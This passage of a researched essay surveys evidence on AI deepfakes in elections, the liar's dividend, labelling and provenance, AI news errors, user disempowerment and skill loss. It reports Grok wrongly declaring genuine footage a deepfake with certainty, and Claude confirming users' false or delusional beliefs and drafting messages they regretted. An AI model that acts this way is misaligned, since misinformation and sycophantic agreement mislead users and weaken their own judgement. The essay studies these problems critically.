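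Greenwood cites a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, in which 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. FiftyPlusOne suggests that AI ads may backfire on the campaigns that use them. That is plausible when viewers recognise an ad as AI, but they won't turn against a campaign for using AI if they don't notice it.

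### Why people can't report being fooled

In an October 2026 poll by Scripps News and Talker Research, 43 percent of voters said they had been fooled by AI ads during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026). That figure is from an updated version of the article, which the network's Detroit station carried. An earlier version that morning gave 40 percent in its title, but the later figure is the one to use.

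Neither figure measures how many people AI ads deceived. People who still believe a fake ad will answer "no" because they don't know it was fake. Those who answer "yes" think they have discovered that an ad was fake, but some may have mistaken a genuine ad for AI.

A rise in the share of people who say AI has fooled them could mean that corrections are working. Suppose 30 of 100 voters take a fake ad for real, and 10 of them later learn the truth. Another 15 wrongly conclude that a genuine ad they had believed was an AI fake. In a poll, 25 people would say AI had fooled them, but only 10 would be right, and the 20 who are still deceived would not be counted. If fact-checkers did a better job and 20 of the 30 learned the truth, the poll figure would rise to 35 percent, though no more people had been fooled.

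"Fooled" could mean mistaking AI footage for a recording, believing a false claim about a candidate, or being unsure for a few seconds. The Scripps article described people who had been "confused or even fooled", but someone who is confused may not have believed anything.

Polls that ask about exposure have a similar weakness. *Fifty-five percent of voters say they've seen AI misinformation this election* (MacKenzie, October 2024) reported a Morning Consult survey of 2,001 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy. Most of those voters thought they had come across AI fakes, in an election where researchers found few that spread widely. They may have seen minor fakes on social media that the reviews did not count, or mistaken ordinary falsehoods and genuine pictures for AI. Such polls do record how common people think AI deception is, and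 that belief can have its own consequences.

### What a missing effect can prove

The lack of a measurable effect on elections is just as easy to overinterpret. Suppose researchers could choose 2,000 voters at random, show half of them a deceptive ad, and ask everyone how they voted. In a close race, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. If the ad lowered its target's vote share by one point, the researchers would usually miss it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, they would need about 39,000 people in each group. Yet a one-point shift from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points, which is enough to decide some elections.

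The reviews of 2024 had no such experiment to draw on. They counted known fakes, looked at how far these had spread, and asked whether the election results looked unusual. The counts may have missed fakes sent in private messages. Voters who had seen a given fake also differed from those who had not, often because they already followed the kind of account that posted it, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the fake's effect. In January 2024, some voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. Investigators traced the call, but nobody knows how many people stayed home because of it.

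The evidence from 2024 suggests that fakes are unlikely to have had very large effects on voters, though small ones remain possible. If fakes had regularly moved voters by 10 points, pollsters would have seen sudden swings after the best-known ones, and the reviews found none. Even that is uncertain for 2026, because total spending doesn't show who saw which ad or what they would otherwise have believed. Campaigns could measure the effect by sending an AI-made ad to some randomly chosen districts and an ordinary ad with the same message to others, then comparing the votes.

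## Whether doubt spreads to genuine information

Deepfakes can harm even people who never fall for one, if those people stop believing genuine recordings. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described one way this could happen in *Deep Fakes* (2019). Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on tape can say that the tape is fake. They called the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence this way the liar's dividend. They thought that teaching people about deepfakes could increase it, because "a skeptical public will be primed to doubt" real recordings (quoted in a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site). Rini's fear that recordings will stop settling arguments also depends on whether such denials work.

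### When politicians cry deepfake

The main evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five online experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most participants read about the incident, but in two experiments about half watched the video and the rest read its transcript.

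In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim appealed to general uncertainty, like Bashar al-Assad's remark that "you can forge anything these days". The other blamed political opponents, to give supporters a reason to back the politician.

Both versions worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a false denial. Across the experiments, support rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, which political psychologists consider a medium-sized effect. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

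Another experiment compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologising, but its small advantage over the plain denial could have been due to chance. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes, so some of the dividend may have little to do with AI. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also work better now than they used to, but their experiment could not test this.

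Denials of video raised support in only one of four comparisons, the November 2022 version that blamed opponents. People may find video harder to dismiss because they have watched the politician say the words and don't have to rely on a reporter. The wording may also have mattered. The politicians denied the written stories but claimed that the videos were deepfakes, which implies that somebody made the effort to fake them. The exception may have arisen because more participants knew about deepfakes by then. The share who had never heard of them fell from 22 percent in the first video experiment to 8 percent in the second. The second also took place just after the midterm elections, when people may have been readier to side with their party.

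These experiments ended before realistic video generators were widely available. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which 182 people in Germany watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or claimed the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

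The large apparent benefit for video comes from comparing a deepfake claim with an apology, so some of the gap probably reflects the harm of admitting fault. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points). Most participants were students, and few would have known either politician. The result shows that a deepfake claim can persuade people to doubt a real video, but it doesn't show that lying works better than saying nothing.

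Neither team found that a false claim of misinformation lowered trust in the media compared with the other responses, except in Schiff and colleagues' experiment with apologies, where trust was lower after a denial. An apology confirms that the reporters were right, so it may have raised trust. In Schiff and colleagues' other experiments, only 23 to 33 percent of the people who saw no response trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall. Participants also saw one or two denials, whereas voters may hear dozens over several years.

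### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

In September 2025, Donald Trump said a video of someone throwing things out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already indicated it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

The best-documented case from 2026 is almost the reverse, because the politician wanted people to believe the video. During the Iran war in March, rumours spread that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had died. When he gave a filmed press briefing, social media users shared a still in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand, a familiar flaw in AI images. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Netanyahu had five fingers on each hand throughout the speech.

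Netanyahu then posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands. Some viewers replied that his coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. The screen showed a date in 2026. The café published its own pictures of the visit, and its interior matched footage from 2025. A detection company found no sign of AI, though an analysis by two Northwestern University researchers gave mixed results. Tuquero cites a count of 218,580 appearances of "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms in nine days, which may include posts that denied it.

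Viewers had some reason to be suspicious. A few months earlier, the Citizen Lab, which investigates digital threats to civil society, had found that an Israeli-backed campaign used AI videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher there, says in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) that "the risk cuts both ways" and that checking everything is "incredibly exhausting". Few people would have compared the café's shelves with old footage themselves.

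People can dismiss real footage without mentioning AI. After missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February, a viral post claimed that pictures of the aftermath came from a 2014 school attack in Pakistan. The German broadcaster DW found that the footage was authentic. Other claims are too vague to check. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after riots in France in October, Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated imagery without saying which images he meant. Some of the images may well have been fake, but his supporters could apply the remark to any clip they disliked.

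Political loyalty influences what people doubt. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions in Sudan to a fake recording of the army's leader, which an Israeli news presenter had shared. People generally distrusted the recording, but mostly because it clashed with their politics. Some gave their support for the army as the reason, and others objected to the presenter. They were right to distrust this recording, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine one.

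### What suspicion costs

When fakes are rare, a suspicious viewer mostly flags genuine items and can be wrong more often than someone who believes everything. Suppose 50 of 1,000 videos are synthetic, and a viewer flags 60 percent of the synthetic videos and 40 percent of the real ones. The viewer flags 30 synthetic videos and 380 real ones, so only about 7 percent of the flagged videos are synthetic. The viewer also misses the other 20 synthetic videos and is therefore wrong 400 times in total, while someone who believed every video would be wrong 50 times.

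The 40 percent figure is close to experimental results. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants judged only 64 percent of authentic clips correctly and mistook about 36 percent for AI. People probably make this mistake less often outside a study.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that 5 percent of the videos are synthetic. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. If half of the 1,000 videos were synthetic, the same viewer would flag 300 fakes and 200 real videos, so 60 percent of the flagged videos would be fake. But Farid's estimate may include fake content other than synthetic video, and the share must vary between feeds. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most synthetic images in that campaign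 reached small audiences, although highly realistic ones drew more engagement than most other political images.

### Whether fakes and warnings reduce trust

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick describe an early experiment on how a deepfake affects people who don't believe it. They showed about 2,000 people in the United Kingdom one of three versions of a well-known fake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. About one in six believed the insult was real, but around a third were unsure. Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

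Two shortened versions of the video left more people unsure than the full version, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is speaking Obama's lines. The evidence that uncertainty then reduces trust is weaker, because the researchers could randomly assign videos but not uncertainty. People who already distrust social media may be quicker to say they are unsure.

Newer studies have measured doubt about other, genuine items. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, showed some of their 100 participants AI videos and the rest real ones. Everyone then watched real videos. Those who had started with AI videos doubted the authenticity of the real ones more and had less confidence in their own judgement, even though the AI videos had been clearly disclosed as AI. The study was small. It also measured these responses straight after the videos, so the doubt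 may not last.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. But many people who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Participants who believed their image was AI-generated, rightly or wrongly, were less likely to rate the outlet highly and about 10 percentage points less likely to be interested in the newsletter. An outlet could therefore lose readers over a real photograph. The cause could again run the other way, since people who think little of an outlet may expect it to use AI.

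Warnings can have a similar effect. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, reports two experiments in which people who had read a warning about deepfakes were more likely to disbelieve real political videos. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false claims, but also true ones. Hoes and colleagues studied misinformation in general, so their results do not show how large the effect would be for deepfakes.

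Whether such a warning is worth giving depends partly on how common fakes are. Suppose it leads the viewer in the earlier example to flag 70 percent of fakes instead of 60, and 45 percent of real videos instead of 40. If 5 percent of 1,000 videos are fake, the viewer catches 5 more fakes but rejects about 48 more real videos. If half are fake, the viewer catches 50 more fakes and rejects 25 more real videos. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the warning helps only when more than a third of the videos are fake. It could still be worth giving when fakes are rarer if believing a fake is much worse than doubting a real video, as with a fake call from a relative asking for money.

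*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that short tips about specific visual flaws helped people detect fake images without reducing their trust in real ones. Earlier training that increased suspicion had repeatedly shown people fakes without real images for comparison. Simon, Altay and Mercier's concern about warnings is therefore well founded for general alarms about misinformation, but less so for brief, specific advice. However, such advice goes out of date when image generators stop producing the flaws it describes.

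### How labels, watermarks and provenance records work

An alternative to training viewers is to tell them where an item came from. The simplest way is a label, a visible notice that AI made or altered the item. A creator can add a label, or a platform can add one when its software detects AI. The European Union and China require labels on AI content, and members of the US Congress have proposed similar rules.

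AI labels are easy to lose when people repost content. In October 2026, a video of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing appeared on Instagram with notices that it was AI. Twelve days later, an account on X posted it with the words "this isn't AI", according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026).

A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the image or sound itself. The program that generates a video makes tiny changes that people don't notice but matching software can find. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) explains how fact-checkers used a watermark to identify a fake video of an officer rescuing a bear cub. OpenAI's checking tool found a watermark called SynthID, which indicated that the video came from OpenAI's tools. But some generators don't add watermarks, so the absence of one cannot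 refute a politician who falsely calls a real video AI-generated.

Provenance records are better suited to that job because they can support a claim that something is genuine. The most widely used standard, C2PA, works roughly as follows. When someone takes a photograph, the camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the image changes. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret digital key. Editing software can add signed entries that list the changes. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and checks that the signature belongs to a trusted camera maker, software company or publisher.

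A valid record shows who signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, since a camera can record actors or film a screen playing a deepfake. Screenshots and many uploads remove the record. Most genuine footage has never had one, so viewers who treated a missing record as a sign of fakery would reject most eyewitness video. A record alone would not have ended the rumours about Netanyahu, because anyone who suspected his government would have had to trust whoever signed the file.

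Chesney and Citron discussed "immutable authentication trails" as a possible remedy for deepfakes. They also imagined people buying an alibi service that would record their whole lives, which would let them disprove any fake but destroy much of their privacy.

### What labels do to readers

A label might make readers distrust accurate information, or it might do too little to stop misleading information from persuading them. Two large experiments from mid-2024 tested these possibilities with written text.

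In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a notice at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced people's interest in the policy. It did not detectably change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation online.

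Perceived accuracy fell less among people who had first read a short, neutral description of generative AI. The results imply a fall of roughly 0.08 points for this group, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. Wang and colleagues suggest that the label was partly a shock to people who knew little about the technology. If so, its effect may have shrunk since 2024. They also note that labeling some text might lead readers to put too much trust in inaccurate text that has no label.

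In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who the author was. The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and 92 percent of the people who saw a label believed it. The estimated difference in persuasion between the AI label and no label was only 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8, so the AI label is unlikely to have had a large effect.

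The label did not reduce perceived accuracy in this experiment, perhaps because it described the model as an expert. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people held firm views, and corrected factual errors in the messages. Readers who judged the arguments on their merits had no strong reason to change their minds when they learned who wrote them. Labels may have a different effect on misleading messages, which neither experiment tested.

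A deepfake may still influence people who believe a warning that it is fake. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), most participants relied on a deepfake's content when judging whether the person in it was guilty, including participants who said they knew it was fake. The framing of the task may explain some of this. Still, the experiments suggest that labels help people recognise what they are looking at but do little to stop it from persuading them. They also suggest that one label does little harm to trust in information generally, though people who see labels all day might react differently.

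### Errors in AI news answers

Doubt can also come from AI systems meant to inform people. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. About 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems.

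If each answer independently had a 45 percent chance of a significant problem, someone who asked five questions would have about a 5 percent chance (0.55 to the fifth power) of getting five answers without one. In practice some topics are easier than others, so errors would cluster. The assistants the journalists tested are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some of the problems concerned sourcing or context, so the 45 percent does not mean that nearly half of the answers were false.

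Errors by AI assistants can damage trust in news organisations that did nothing wrong. If an assistant attributes an invented quotation to a broadcaster, a reader who discovers the mistake may blame the broadcaster. If the mistake goes unnoticed, the reader will believe something false and think a reputable source supports it.

An AI assistant can also tell people that genuine evidence is fake. During the rumours about Netanyahu, X users asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, whether the footage was real. According to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Grok said the press briefing was AI-generated and cited the supposed six fingers, even though fact-checkers had already addressed the claim. NDTV reports that when a user asked about the café video, Grok replied that it was "100% sure" the video was a deepfake. These users got wrong answers even though they did what media literacy courses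 recommend and checked a suspicious video before believing it.

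## Whether people are handing over their own decisions

The X users who asked Grok about Netanyahu's video let a chatbot make a judgement for them. People do the same with doctors, accountants and satellite navigation, usually without harm. They are delegating a decision if they would notice it going badly and could then make it themselves or ask someone else. If either condition isn't met, they have lost control of the decision. Users who still think the video is a deepfake have lost control of that judgement because they haven't noticed it was wrong. Those who read a fact-check the next day and changed their minds had only delegated it.

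Few studies check whether people can take back a decision they have handed to AI. Researchers have instead looked for signs of trouble in chatbot conversations, tested what people can do without AI after using it, and asked people how much they would miss it.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week of December 2025 for signs that either fear was coming true. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

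They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Claude might distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressuring them to rank economic needs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Or it might distort their action by drafting a public comment that doesn't reflect their position, which they send because they are short of time.

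Of the three distortions, distorted beliefs are an information problem, and the other two concern personal control. Distorted beliefs only partly overlap with the loss of shared information, because each false belief belongs to one person. But when a chatbot confirms a man's false belief that his neighbours are spying on him, he and his neighbours share fewer facts than before.

The definition excludes many of the complaints people make about AI and thinking. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. On this view, sailors who switched from the stars to GPS lost a skill but didn't lose power. Deferring to someone else's judgement doesn't count by itself.

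A transcript rarely shows what a person values or does afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, the rating was moderate if the AI agreed with a questionable belief and severe if it confirmed a delusion. For actions, it was moderate if the user regularly handed over isolated but significant decisions, and severe if they handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

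The study and Anthropic's summary of it give these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Among the categories measured, actions have the highest rate of moderate cases and the lowest rate of severe ones. Quite a few people let Claude make an occasional decision or write an important message, but very few hand over decisions across their whole lives. Most of this looks like delegation. Still, at Claude's rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

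The rates for severe cases are rough estimates. More than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that measure "severe" and "moderate" count as agreement. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe. If Claude wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. Severe cases wrongly rated as moderate would offset some of this. The first filter also missed at least a tenth of the conversations that should have reached the second stage.

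About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. In the relationship conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word for some users, with emojis and timing instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and those users came back for the next message.

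Claude more often agreed with what users already suspected, using words like "CONFIRMED", and they built on its answers. It seldom invented the false beliefs itself. Anthropic stresses that users asked for this help and rarely objected to it, and so were "voluntarily ceding" their judgement.

A choice can be voluntary and still hard to reverse. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, writing things like "it wasn't me". They couldn't unsend the messages, but they had noticed the problem and could write the next one themselves. Other users came to believe in conspiracies, and some of them ended relationships or moved home as a result. Most expressed no regret. These are the clearest cases of lost control in the study, although the damage began with the users' beliefs, not with a decision they had handed over.

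### How users rated these conversations

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs up more often than rated conversations did on average.

Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own, but above-average ratings when they had adopted a false belief. A company can therefore use ratings to detect messages that users regret, but not false beliefs.

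Companies that train models on people's ratings often use a preference model, a program that predicts which of several answers people would like best. Researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. The answers it chose were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random. This suggests that training on preferences neither strongly encourages disempowering answers nor eliminates them.

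The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because the share also rose within those topics. Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June can't fully explain the increase either, because the share rose over several months.

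Some of the trend may come from changes in who gives ratings and why. Suppose 5 of 100 rated conversations are worrying and 45 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model reduces the complaints to 20, the worrying share rises from 5 percent to 6.7 percent (5 of 75), although nobody is using Claude differently. Users may also have become more willing to discuss painful subjects. The ratings can't separate these explanations, and they come from people who chose to give feedback.

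### Doctors working without AI

Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera can use software that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 of these examinations.

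The result is alarming because the doctors were experts, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect the doctors became less focused when the software was off. But a comparison of two periods can't show that AI caused the fall in detection rates, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and performed nearly twice as many examinations as before. Detection rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, which could happen if those earlier rates had been partly luck.

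With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, no better than before they had it. They may have become so much worse that the software couldn't make up the difference, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had such software, while they used it, and after they stopped. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7 percent of examinations before, 31.5 percent with the software and 30.0 percent afterwards. The researchers found no sign of lost skill, but for the six experienced doctors the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

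The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors could have taken the task back, but they might not have realised they needed to, because doctors don't notice when they miss an adenoma.

Long use may do more lasting damage. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had relied for over a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence that doctors had lost skills through using AI in only one study, the Polish one.

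### Learning with a chatbot

Experiments that randomly assign who gets AI are much better evidence about cause. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with only their textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints, with input from teachers, and avoided giving answers.

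*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students with the hints did 127 percent better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse. The ordinary chatbot therefore harmed learning in this school, and the design of the chatbot mattered. The students who used it had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one, and they could put that right by studying the topic again if they realised they hadn't learned it.

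*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants could use GPT-5 while they worked on fractions or reading questions, then lost access without warning. In the larger of the two fraction experiments, they solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for those who worked without AI throughout. In the reading experiment, the figures were 76 and 89 percent, and the AI group skipped 8 percent of the questions, compared with 1 percent for the other group.

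Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after only 10 to 15 minutes of use, so the effect may have worn off later that day. Participants also got the same pay whether or not they tried. Some may have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing the assistant, while remaining just as able to persist at something they cared about.

How people used the AI seems to matter as much as whether they had it. In the larger fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI. This comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the lower scores, because people chose how to use the assistant. The groups had similar scores on a short test beforehand, but those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

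Fan points out that this research has the same problem, because experimenters have randomly assigned chatbots and types of feedback but never how much of the thinking a person does. She also cites an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the scores people later got without it, and most of the gain lasted a week. People who used the assistant to explain ideas gained the most. But in an experiment by Barcaui, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

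Delegating work to AI can be harder to reverse when people lack the skill to do it themselves. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested software engineers who learned an unfamiliar set of coding tools, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, and the AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, and an engineer who can't find faults will struggle to tell when the assistant has made a mistake. The study had only 52 participants, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

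*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers far more people but can't establish cause and effect. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested heavier reliance on AI improved more slowly, except for those linked to two elite contests. Those users may have used AI to practise more effectively, or they may have been more talented and motivated.

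People can also misjudge what they have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, and then alone again. In the final round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. They consistently did better with AI than they later did alone, so anyone who judged their own ability by their results with AI would have been too confident.

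None of this shows that AI is making whole populations less capable. As Fan argues, researchers have measured skill only in small experiments, not in the datasets that cover millions of conversations.

### The fear of dependency and the experience of it

People who fear becoming dependent on AI are, on average, less dependent on it than people who don't. In a national survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 56 percent were at least somewhat worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. About a fifth of the worried group said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who were not worried.

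These figures imply that roughly 26 percent of Americans would feel significant disruption (0.56 × 1/5 + 0.44 × 1/3) and that fewer than half of that group worry about dependency. People who used AI at work every day were less likely to worry (46 percent) than those who never used it at work (62 percent).

Anthropic calls dependency "a mostly anticipatory fear", meaning that people expect it but have not yet experienced it. They may also worry about other people becoming dependent. Educators, for example, were among the most worried occupational groups, perhaps because of what they see in their students.

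Another possibility is that worried people avoid AI and so would lose little without it. Suppose 30 percent of worried people and 50 percent of unworried people use AI daily, and that two-thirds of daily users in both groups would feel disruption, while nobody else would. Then 20 percent of the worried and 33 percent of the unworried would feel it, as in the survey. In this example, worry affects whether people use AI daily but not how dependent daily users are.

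Experience could also reassure people, if they find that they still check AI's answers and make the decisions themselves. Or it could hide the problem, so that the people who rely on AI most are the least likely to notice what they can no longer do. The puzzle experiment makes this plausible, since good results with AI concealed weaker results without it. But in Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, those who valued AI's emotional support were more likely than others to fear dependence, so at least some heavy users do notice.

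The survey's two questions also measure different things. Someone who would feel disruption if AI vanished may only be losing a convenience. Losing email would disrupt an office worker just as much, but that wouldn't mean email had taken over their thinking. Conversely, a student who has never learned to write an essay might feel no disruption until the next exam.

A single survey can't show which of these explanations is right. Researchers would need to follow the same people as they started using AI, ask about their worries, and regularly test their skills without it. If skills and worry both fell, that would support the idea that people don't notice the loss. If skills held steady, the people who weren't worried would have been right.

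### What these studies leave out

All of these studies concern individuals, so they can't show whether people are losing control over institutions. Sharma and colleagues write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the distortions they measured. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but their participants worked on fractions for 15 minutes, which can't show whether companies and governments still depend on people.

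The Polish clinics illustrate the difference. The doctors didn't choose when to use AI, because the trial's schedule determined when it was on. The trial didn't need patients' consent, partly because the software already had routine approval. Both arrangements may have been sensible. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas. To study institutional control, they would have had to ask whether a doctor could refuse to use the software, whether a patient could insist on an examination without it, and who could overrule them.

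## How firm public opinion is

In Anthropic's national survey, most of the Americans who worried about becoming dependent on AI would not miss it. Some may never have thought about dependency until the questionnaire listed it. Polls can't easily separate them from people who have worried about it for years, because both groups tick the same box.

In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. Many changed sides so erratically that he doubted they had ever held an opinion on some of the issues. The overall percentages hardly moved, because switches in opposite directions offset each other. A steady percentage is therefore weak evidence that individuals have made up their minds.

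### What counts as worried

Anthropic paid for its survey, and YouGov questioned 51,993 people in November and December 2025. Respondents chose which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally, then rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic reported that 64 percent worried about job loss, 56 percent about cognitive dependency and 52 percent about misinformation.

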